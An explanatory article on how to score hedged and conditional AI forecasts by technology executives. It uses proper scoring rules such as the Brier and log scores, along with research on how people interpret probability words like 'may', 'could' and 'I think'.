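# How to score hedged and conditional AI forecasts by technology executives

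## What a forecast must contain before it can be scored

Technology executives often predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone, such as writing most software, taking over certain jobs, or becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Scoring such a forecast means waiting for the deadline, deciding whether the event happened (which forecasters call resolution), and comparing the outcome with the confidence the speaker expressed. These scoring methods began in meteorology. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes their later use in economics, psychology and public forecasting tournaments.

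A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain tomorrow provides most of what a scorer needs, including a probability, an outcome and a date. Executives seldom provide as much. They hedge, using words such as "could", "as early as" or "by some definitions" to weaken a claim's likelihood, date, definition or scope. Hedging is often honest, since nobody knows when these milestones will arrive, but it can also be convenient. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying expert prediction, thinks high-status pundits stay vague to survive. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said they describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can check them afterwards. Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, require explicit probabilities on well-defined outcomes by set dates.

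### The five parts

A complete forecast includes an event, a scope, a date, a likelihood and any condition it depends on. The forecasts of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are useful for showing what happens when a part is missing, because he publishes many of them in his own essays, where the exact wording is on record.

A forecast must define the event it predicts. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected 2026 to bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", but he did not define an insight. A scorer has to decide whether a proof of a minor open problem in mathematics would count, whether it would still count if a person had picked the problem, and how new an insight must be to qualify as "novel".

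Scope is how much of the world a forecast covers. In the same essay, Altman predicted "whole classes of jobs going away" but did not name the classes or the countries, or say whether a class counts as gone when a tenth of its workers remain. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code but did not specify whose code.

A forecast's date is often harder to pin down than it looks. In a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", and added that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen. Counting from the essay's date gives a deadline between March 2030 and June 2038, but Altman's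 caveat means that even the later date is not firm.

A single verb can make a forecast's likelihood unclear. Altman's essay stated that 2026 "will likely see" the novel insights, and in the next sentence that "2027 may see the arrival of robots" able to do tasks in the real world. He presumably meant the robots to be less certain than the insights, but we can't tell by how much. *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on the essay, called this a bold prediction "modulo the 'may'" and the undefined terms, both of which make it hard to score.

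Altman predicted that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. If the 2030s bring abundant intelligence and energy but many people still lack decent housing, a defender can blame the governance. The forecast cannot fail unless someone defines the condition of good governance beforehand.

Here is the robot forecast with all five parts filled in: "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2027 at least one company will be selling, in the United States, a robot that can clear a table and load a dishwasher in a home it has never entered before, provided that no federal rule bans such robots." A forecast restated in this way, as an event that anyone can check, is called an operationalisation. Altman supplied the robots, the year and the word "may". The scorer made up everything else, including the household tasks, and a different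 scorer could write a version that is much easier or harder to meet.

### Steve Ballmer and the iPhone

A forecast can sound definite and still be vague in this way. In April 2007, two months before Apple put the first iPhone on sale, Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said in an interview, "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share ..." Fortune (2008) later quoted the interview in a collection of dumb iPhone predictions.

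Although iPhones have since become common, a scorer cannot mark this forecast false without its truth condition, the state of the world that would make it true. Ballmer did not define "significant", name the market or set a date. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a guide to the 2015 book *Superforecasting* by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives two figures that support opposite verdicts. The iPhone had 42% of the US smartphone market, which makes Ballmer clearly wrong, and 6% of the world market for all mobile phones, which the guide describes as far from significant.

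Market data from late 2013 show the same split. Comscore (2013), which surveys phone owners, found that 40.6% of American smartphone subscribers used an iPhone in the three months to October. Gartner (2014), which counts sales, gave Apple 6.7% of all mobile phones sold worldwide in the third quarter of that year, and 12.1% of smartphones. Even within one country, the share depends on the measure. Evans (2012), in *US Q3 handset market*, pointed out that the iPhone made up about half of US smartphone sales, while surveys of phones in use suggested closer to a third.

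The rest of Ballmer's answer suggests that he meant the market for all phones worldwide, which is also the reading most favourable to him. In the transcript of his *USA Today* interview with Lieberman (2007), he went on to talk about the 1.3 billion phones sold, and said he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60% to 80% of them than have the "2% or 3%, which is what Apple might get".

Ballmer's estimate for Apple, two or three percent of 1.3 billion phones a year, comes to 26 to 39 million. Gartner (2014) put Apple's 2013 total at 150.8 million, or 8.3% of all mobile phones, third in the world behind Samsung and Nokia. Whether 8.3% is "significant" is debatable, but it is well above 3%, though Ballmer had hedged his estimate with "might".

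The missing date also counts against Ballmer. IDC (2026), another firm that tracks shipments, put Apple first in the world in 2025 with 19.7% of smartphones. Gartner had expected nine in ten phones to be smartphones by 2018. If that proportion held in 2025, Apple's share of all phones was about 18%, and the defence that worked in 2013 looks weak. Klaehne (2026) reported in *Q3 2026 US Smartphone Shipments Fell 9% YoY* that Apple's share of US shipments had reached 57%. Ballmer may well have been talking only about the next few years and a $500 phone, since he gave the price as his reason, but he did not say so.

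Tetlock and Gardner's defense of Ballmer is therefore weaker than it first appears, and Ballmer did not use it himself. Shortform notes that in 2009 he admitted he had seriously underestimated the iPhone. Tetlock and Gardner are still right about the method. A scorer who marks the claim false should be able to state which market, measure and year the verdict rests on.

### Turning confidence into a score

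Ballmer's forecast was fully precise only about the likelihood. "No chance" means 0%, which a scorer can use in a calculation. Two scoring formulas are common.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is log2(1/p), measured in bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and the log score to Good in 1952.

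Suppose an executive gives a 70% chance that her company will release a household robot this year, and the year ends without one. Her Brier score is (0.7 − 0)², which is 0.49. She had given 30% to what actually happened, so her log score is log2(1/0.3), about 1.74 bits. Had the robot come out, she would have scored 0.09 and about 0.51 bits. For comparison, a shrug of 50% costs 0.25 and exactly 1 bit whatever happens. (Some writers, Shortform among them, use an older version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale her miss would cost 0.98, so it pays to check which version a published score uses.)

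Scoring rules square the difference between forecast and outcome, or take a logarithm, because simpler rules invite exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on reasoning under uncertainty, gives the example of a meteorologist whose pay equals the probability she assigned to the weather that occurred. Suppose she believes that rain is 70% likely. She can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, if she reports 70%, but 0.70 if she reports 100%, so she earns more on average by claiming a certainty she does not have.

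Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The Brier and log scores are both proper. The table shows the expected score for each of four reports by a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
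| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier column follows from a line of algebra. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and states x, her expected score is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (x − q)². The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which she can't change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when x equals q.

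Marking forecasts right or wrong is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this method registers only which side of 50% a forecast fell on, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by misreporting her probability, but she has no reason to report it exactly.

The infinite entry in the table matters for executives who make absolute predictions. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes that the log score is unbounded when someone gives zero probability to an event that then occurs, while the quadratic score is bounded. If a scorer codes "no chance" as 0% and decides that the iPhone's share was significant, Ballmer gets a Brier score of 1, which is the worst possible, but later successes can still improve his average. On the log score he gets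 an infinite penalty, and his average stays infinite however well he forecasts afterward. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a scorer should choose the rule before looking at the results.

A proper scoring rule stops the scorer from rewarding bluster after the fact, but it doesn't make an executive honest. Altman's pay doesn't depend on his Brier score, and when a claim is hedged, the scorer usually has to supply the probability it implies.

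### Why one outcome says so little

The executive who said 70% and scored 0.49 may have been exactly right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Shortform compares this to drawing from a bag with twenty red balls and one blue. Someone who says red is likely and then draws blue was unlucky, but the claim was still correct.

A single event can even favour the worse forecaster. Suppose a milestone has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another, who is overconfident, says 95%. If the milestone arrives, which happens 70% of the time, the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.09. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, the accurate forecaster comes out ahead if at least two of the events fail to happen, and the chance of that is about 85%. Over a hundred questions, the accurate forecaster's chance of coming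 out ahead is above 99%. This is why Waghmare and Ziegel compare forecasters by average scores over many forecasts.

A long record also lets a scorer check calibration, for example whether about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% occur. But average scores are comparable only when the questions are about equally hard. Shortform gives the example of a forecaster in Phoenix who predicts "hot and sunny" every day in June and earns a nearly perfect score with no particular skill. An executive who forecasts only that next year's models will beat this year's can score well for much the same reason.

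### What happened, what was reasonable and what people heard

People who argue over a famous prediction are often arguing about different questions. They may disagree about whether the event happened, whether the speaker had good grounds for sounding so sure, or whether readers came away believing something the speaker never quite said. Each question needs its own evidence.

Altman's best-known forecast for 2025 shows how far apart they can be. In a January blog post, which VentureBeat quoted at the time, he wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change what companies produce in a material way. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions.)

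A scorer checks whether the forecast came true by looking at companies at the end of 2025. Newport took the answer to be no in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had brought agents "that can do real cognitive work". The two may not disagree about any fact. Agents that can do real work might exist for a year before they change the output of many companies, and the forecast mentioned both the agents and the change in output.

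Whether Altman's confidence was reasonable depends on how much he expressed and what he could have known in January 2025. Newport called the sentence a bold prediction, but if "may" meant about 40%, such forecasts should fail more often than they succeed, and a failure would give a Brier score of only 0.16. Ballmer, by contrast, gave the iPhone zero chance of success before anyone could buy it, which would have been too confident even if it had flopped. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, an article for managers, criticize the remark because it left Microsoft no room to consider other scenarios.

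Whether a statement misled people depends on how they understood it, so the outcome can't settle the question. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported that Altman had predicted agents "will" join the workforce. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* went further and presented the same passage as a forecast of AGI in 2025. Altman's post said that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI, but gave no date. In an interview published around the same time, he said AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which runs to January 2029.

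Whoever wrote the headline deserves much of the blame for that. Altman may deserve some too, because he put an undated claim about AGI directly before a dated one about agents and could have guessed how the press would combine them. To settle this, a researcher would have to compare what people believed after reading the post with what people believed after seeing only the coverage.

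## What "could", "may" and "I think" say about likelihood

Altman's readers had to decide how likely he meant by "may" when he wrote about AI agents. American officials had the same problem in March 1951, when the Central Intelligence Agency's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalled the confusion almost fourteen years later in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after the warning, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds.

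Kent then put the question to the other members of the board that had approved the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He found this more worrying than the chairman's misreading, since the board had spent months agreeing on sentences that its members understood differently.

Yugoslavia was not attacked in 1951. If we read the warning as a 20% chance of attack, its Brier score is 0.04, which looks like good forecasting. At Kent's own 65% the score is 0.42, and at 80% it is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

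Kent's remedy was a chart that matched a few phrases to numbers, which led to today's official tables. He deliberately gave "possible" no number because he wanted analysts to keep that word for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. He listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms. By that usage, an executive who says robots "may" arrive in 2027 has not given a probability. But Kent admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a fairly low chance, somewhere below 20, 30 or 40 percent.

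He also noticed that "could" sometimes describes an ability. An analyst might write that the Soviets could develop a certain radar, with no evidence that they were doing so. AI executives use the word this way too. "AI could do a junior lawyer's work by 2027" may be a forecast that law firms will use AI for this work, or only that a model will be able to do it. A model might have the ability for years before any firm relies on it.

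### How people put numbers on words

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article, Wark tested the problem on a larger scale by asking 240 intelligence analysts to choose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Sixty-three policy officers answered a shorter version. The table gives the analysts' answers for some words that executives also use.

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
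|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% | 91% |
| Expect | 80% | 64% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |

When respondents marked several neighbouring figures, Wark recorded the average, so someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as 50%. The 50% figures in the table therefore combine people who took a word to mean an even chance with people who had no particular number in mind, so they don't show that "could" means an even chance.

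Later research is also weak on the words that matter here. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018 and calculated an average probability for each of 35 expressions. The averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The list does not include "can", "could", "may" or "might", and the nearest entries are words such as "maybe" and "possible".

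People agree more on how to rank these words than on what probability each one expresses. Vogel and colleagues cite earlier findings that each person uses such words fairly consistently, and that British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked a set of them in much the same order but gave them quite different numerical values. This supports reading Altman's "may" for the robots as weaker than his "likely" for the insights.

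Kent's problem also persists in business. *Words of estimative probability*, an online chapter that borrows his title, describes a survey by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, who asked 1,700 people to assign percentages to common phrases. Nine in ten answers for "real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%, the same spread Kent found on his board. For "likely", the range was 55% to 90%.

Publishing a glossary helps less than one might hope. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5% to 20%. An answer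 of 1% to 15% shares 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%.

When readers had no numbers to consult, the average overlap was 32%. It rose to 66% when the official range appeared in brackets right after the word. Putting the same range behind a link or in a pop-up made no substantial difference. Altman's readers had no official range to look up, and "may" is vaguer than any of the words in this experiment.

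### The best battery in the batch

Experiments on "can" and "will" suggest that speakers often choose such words for a reason other than to express a percentage. Anyone who asks people what a word means in percentages is assuming that speakers choose it to express one.

In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how much a product varied and asked them to complete natural sentences about it. In one case, laptop batteries lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours, the minimum, or 2.5 hours, the middle value, but that it *can* last 3.5 hours, the maximum. The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes. When people added a qualifier, they tended to use "at least" or "about" with "will" and "up to" with "can".

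After these four experiments on what speakers say, Teigen and Filkuková ran a fifth on how people interpret the statements. People sometimes took "will" to mean that an outcome was certain, but more often that it was just probable. They understood "can" to mean that something was possible, yet still took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes. So when a salesman thinking of the best battery in the batch says a battery can last 3.5 hours, the customer expects it to last about that long.

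In studies, the maximum outcome that people call "possible" typically has a 5% to 10% chance, according to *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023). Sometimes it has much less. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career studying probability words, Teigen (2025) described a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked students to complete the sentence "it is possible to win", and 80% of them wrote $1,000. When he asked what it was "almost impossible" to win, they wrote $1,000 again.

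The gap between what a speaker means and what a listener understands can appear within one person. Juanchich and colleagues report an earlier study in which participants saw a range of forecasts for sea-level rise and said that a rise of 45 centimetres was "possible". The forecasts gave that rise a 10% chance, but the same participants then put it at 50%.

In one of their experiments, Juanchich and colleagues tested a possible explanation, that people were treating the figure as a limit rather than an exact prediction. Only a minority read such predictions as "at least" or "at most", and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest.

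The same paper also limits how far the battery result applies. In the older studies, the researchers supplied the probability word and participants supplied the number. Juanchich and colleagues had 114 British participants supply both. Only about 15% of the usable sentences named an extreme value. Most people chose the middle value, which was also the most common, and described it as "likely" or "expected". Over a quarter of the sentences made no sense and were excluded, but the pattern held in later experiments where people picked from a menu.

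People's preference for extremes seems to depend on the word. In a follow-up with a lopsided range of battery lives, four of the nine participants who chose "possible", "unlikely" or "certain" named an extreme, compared with 1% of everyone else. Nine people are too few to give a precise rate. The sentences all began with "It is", so participants couldn't choose "can" or "could".

This limit matters to a scorer mainly when an executive says "likely" or "I expect". She is then probably naming the outcome she thinks most typical, so it would be wrong to treat it as the edge of the range. When she says "could", she is using a word associated with extreme outcomes. An interview may encourage that choice of word, since participants in the same series of experiments rated extreme predictions as more interesting, though less useful, than middling ones.

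Participants who chose their own words overestimated even the middle outcome, giving it a 64% chance on average when the chart in front of them showed about 30%. When there are many possible outcomes, the most likely one can easily have a probability below half.

### The speaker's probability and the listener's

The speaker and the listener assign different probabilities to a "could" claim. Suppose an executive says that AI could be answering half of her company's customer calls by December. She is describing the best case, which she gives a 10% chance, but her audience thinks she means something closer to 50%.

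| | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Listener's 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If people are still answering the calls in December, her defenders will point out that she only said "could" and claim a score of 0.01. If the AI is answering them, her defenders will say she predicted it and claim 0.25. Assuming her 10% is accurate, a speaker who can choose the reading afterwards can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.034. A forecaster who stated 10% in advance could expect 0.09, the lowest expected score any single number can get. Even under a proper scoring rule, vague wording can therefore score better than an accurate probability unless the scorer settles on a reading before knowing the outcome.

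The speaker's 10% is the right number for judging whether she was overconfident, and the listeners' 50% for judging whether she misled them.

Speakers sometimes think an outcome is more likely than listeners infer from their hedged wording. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research on politeness and notes that doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise this, but not always. An executive who privately expects her product to eliminate many of her customers' jobs has similar reasons to say only that it "could".

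A bad outcome may also sound more likely than a good one described in the same words. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen asked people how common the effects of cosmetics, drugs and other products were. Respondents thought negative side effects that "can" occur were more common than the products' intended benefits. If that carries over to technology, a warning that AI could destroy jobs would sound more likely to come true than a promise that it could cure diseases, even if the speaker thought the two equally likely.

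Listeners also give positive wording more credit once the event has happened, even when it suggests a lower probability. In his lecture, Teigen described an experiment with two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. He told a different group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two thirds chose the one who said "possible".

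If "possible" meant 50% and "not quite certain" meant 70%, the forecasters' Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.09, so the one participants preferred would have the worse (higher) score. Participants seem to have rewarded that forecaster for suggesting the right outcome. Executives who say that something "may" happen can expect the same credit when it does, which is a good reason to score their forecasts with numbers instead of impressions.

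### What "I think" adds

Altman began with "I think" when he said that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, and so did Amodei in 2025 when he predicted that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. Unlike "could", which describes the world, "I think" seems to describe the speaker. Taken literally, Amodei's sentence would be true as long as he believed the prediction, whatever share of code AI went on to write.

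People generally hear a statement that begins with "I think" as a claim about the world rather than a report of the speaker's state of mind. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who says he thinks George W. Bush was to blame for the September 11 attacks. We say he is wrong, even if he is reporting his own belief accurately.

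Nagel's survey of the linguistics suggests that people use "I think" in several ways. Americans say it about once every three minutes in unplanned speech. In one study of cases where it was used as an aside, it softened the claim more than 80% of the time. It can also express doubt about a single detail, as in "the story was in I think the October issue", where the speaker is sure about the story and unsure only about the month. Sometimes it is filler, like "um", that gives the speaker more time. And it can make a claim stronger, especially in matters of taste or politics, where "*I* think" sets the speaker apart from people who disagree.

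Stress helps to tell these uses apart, but a printed interview doesn't show it. "I *think* we'll get there" is hesitant, while "*I* think we'll get there" sounds like a challenge to doubters. If the verdict depends on the difference, the scorer should listen to the recording. The position of "I think" can also show what the speaker doubts. An executive who says "we'll have it by, I think, March" may be unsure only of the date.

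Altman's sentence contained both "I think" and "probably", but it should be scored as a plain "probably" under the rule Kent proposed for the phrase "we believe it likely". Kent argued that writers add "we believe" out of modesty and almost never mean to change the odds, so he took the probability from "likely" alone. If each part stood for 75%, multiplying them would give 56%, which he called ridiculous.

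### Does "I think" mean more than 50%?

Amodei's forecast had no "probably", so a scorer has to rely more on "I think" to judge how likely he considered the outcome. Philosophers disagree about how much confidence belief requires. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that a person only has to think a claim likely to believe it, whereas stating it outright requires something closer to complete confidence.

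Much of their evidence comes from what sounds natural. "It's raining but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine. People also find it reasonable to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, but they would hesitate to state it as fact before the draw.

A third argument is that "I don't think she's coming" normally means "I think she's not coming". "Want" behaves the same way, but stronger expressions such as "need" and "be certain" do not, which suggests to Hawthorne and his co-authors that "think" is weak too. Scorers can use this observation whoever is right about "think". An executive who says "I don't think we'll have AGI by 2027" is forecasting that it won't arrive by then, rather than declining to forecast.

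Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, is unconvinced. He thinks the sentence about rain sounds fine because "I believe" softens a statement about the weather rather than reporting a belief. A listener notices the unnecessary words and infers that the speaker is not fully committed. The speaker can use the sentence this way even if she doesn't, strictly speaking, believe that it is raining. Clarke also argues that other everyday English expressions for belief fail the tests of weakness, so a weak "think" would not prove that belief itself is weak. Nagel questions the lottery example because philosophers disagree about whether it seems reasonable to believe the ticket will lose.

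Both sides accept that "I think it will happen" often conveys less than "it will happen". A scorer needs to know how much less, and can leave most of this debate unsettled. The best argument for a minimum of 50% comes from Lauer, in *‘I believe’ in a ranking-theoretic analysis of ‘believe’*. It makes sense to say that it might be raining and it might not, but "I believe it's raining and I believe it isn't" is a contradiction. A threshold above 50% would explain why, because nobody can consistently assign both a probability above 50%.

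Lauer himself rejects a simple threshold because of a problem that also arises when executives make several predictions at once. Someone who says "I think the robot will be ready" and "I think regulators will approve it" seems committed to thinking that both will happen. But if each has a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 36%. Lauer instead replaces probabilities with ranks of plausibility, which can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

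There is also a good case that "I think" can go below 50%. On the weak view, as Clarke describes it, believing something means thinking it likelier than the alternatives under discussion. Suppose an executive gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2028 and no other year more than 20%. If asked when it will arrive, she can naturally say "I think 2028", even though she should say she thinks not if asked whether it will arrive that year. "I think 2028" is her best guess among many years, much like the middle battery life that people called "likely" at 30%. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues against the weak view, but calls it currently popular and lists seven recent papers defending it.

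The probability implied by "I think" depends more on the number of alternatives than on the phrase itself. When a claim can only come true or not, such as that a milestone will be reached by a deadline, "I think it will" should count as more than 50%, since the speaker has taken a side. When she picks one year or one company out of many, the phrase shows only that she considers it the most likely, which could still mean less than 50%.

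Amodei's forecast has a deadline, so even a charitable reading should put it above 50%. A strict scorer could treat his "I think" as filler and score the "will" that followed it, which most of Wark's analysts placed at or near 100%. If the forecast failed, his penalty would be 0.30 at a reading of 55% and 0.90 at 95%. The analysts' most common answer for "believe" was 70%, which lies between those readings, but barely half of the analysts came within ten points of it.

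A sincere "I think" can still mislead. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued over payments from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued as well. The Court held that an honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Failing to disclose one junior lawyer's doubts would not be enough if more senior colleagues had approved. The case concerned a share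 offering and the legality of existing contracts, but the same distinction applies to AI forecasts. If an executive says "I think AI will write 90% of our code by June" and doesn't mention that her engineering chiefs all expect it to take two more years, she may be sincere and still give her audience a false idea of what the forecast is based on.

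## Assigning a probability to a hedged claim

In June 2025 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, told AI students in San Francisco that digital superintelligence "may happen this year" and, if it didn't, "next year for sure". He defined digital superintelligence as AI "smarter than any human at anything". jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, recorded both statements.

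Musk predicted an event using two dates and two expressions of likelihood, but he gave no numerical probabilities. To score the claim, someone has to assign one probability to "may" and another to "for sure". A scorer can look the words up in a table of probabilities, ask several people what the passage conveys, use a range of probabilities, or decline to score the claim.

### Looking the words up

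American intelligence analysts have an official table of probability ranges in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203. The last three columns below add the midpoint of each range and the Brier score for that midpoint.

| Terms | Range | Midpoint | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
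| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 67.5% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.94 |

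The scorer finds the word that expresses likelihood, looks up its range in the table and takes the midpoint. If an executive says household robots are "likely" by December and none appears, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.46. Scorers who follow the table will reach the same figure and can't adjust it to favor a speaker they like.

The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because confidence in the directive describes the basis for a judgment. Executives often combine the two. If one says "we're very confident that AGI is likely by 2028", the scorer should apply the table to "likely" and leave "very confident" out of the calculation.

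This method assumes that speakers use the words as the table defines them, but executives have never agreed to do so. Analysts have been instructed to, but a contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, called the table restrictive and cumbersome and thought analysts were unlikely to consult it.

The table also has no entry for the words executives like best, such as "may", "could", "I think" and "for sure". "For sure" presumably belongs in or just above the top band, but "may" has no obvious place. A scorer could borrow a range from Wark, who proposed 40% to 60% for "may" after surveying intelligence analysts. He published a range only when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "May" barely met that threshold, and "might" and "could" did not. But when an analyst gave a spread of figures, Wark recorded the average, so some of the agreement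 on "may" could come from analysts who had no particular number in mind.

### Asking readers what the passage conveys

A word can mean different things in different sentences, and a table can't allow for that. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, had people read whole documents instead. The fourteen documents covered Iran, Iraq, South Africa, Sudan and terrorism. Nine were forecasts from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three came from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which are joint assessments by US intelligence agencies.

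The researchers listed all 237 events that the documents forecast without a condition, keeping the original wording even when it was very vague. Experienced professionals read each document and estimated the probability it conveyed for each event, ignoring their own opinions, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, judged whether the events had happened. They didn't know whether an event had been forecast to occur or not to occur.

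One 2007 estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in Iraq. Three readers put the chance that Turkey would do it by July 2009 at 70%, 30% and 50%, presumably because determination doesn't guarantee success. The two people judging the outcome also disagreed, and the event was not scored. A company's claim that it is "committed to" shipping a robot next year would cause the same problems.

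Most events were easier, and a majority of readers gave a number for all but one of the 237. Three people read all fourteen documents, and their answers had a correlation of 0.70 on the 201 events where all three gave one. But some readers gave consistently higher numbers than others. One averaged 71% and another 62%, so anyone comparing executives should have the same readers score every executive's forecasts.

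The outcomes were also hard to judge, and only 187 of the events ended up with a verdict. When two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. Lehner and colleagues estimated from this that each judge was right about 88% of the time, and found that correcting for the errors hardly changed the results.

The gap in average inferred probability between events that happened (74%) and events that didn't (52%) was small. The mean error, the absolute difference between probability and outcome, was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for someone who answered 50% every time. Calibration was much better, with events happening about as often as their inferred probabilities implied. The average discrepancy was 11 percentage points, similar to that in studies where political experts stated their own probabilities.

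Lehner and colleagues attribute the poor error score to which events the analysts chose to forecast. Analysts tend to write about events they consider probable but not obvious, and 61% of the scored forecasts had probabilities between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts of about 75% would have a mean error of about 0.37. Executives probably choose events in a similar way, since they seldom give interviews about milestones they expect to miss.

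The plain distance is also a bad way to compare speakers because, like the meteorologist's pay, it rewards exaggeration. A scorer can keep the readers' probabilities but use the Brier score instead.

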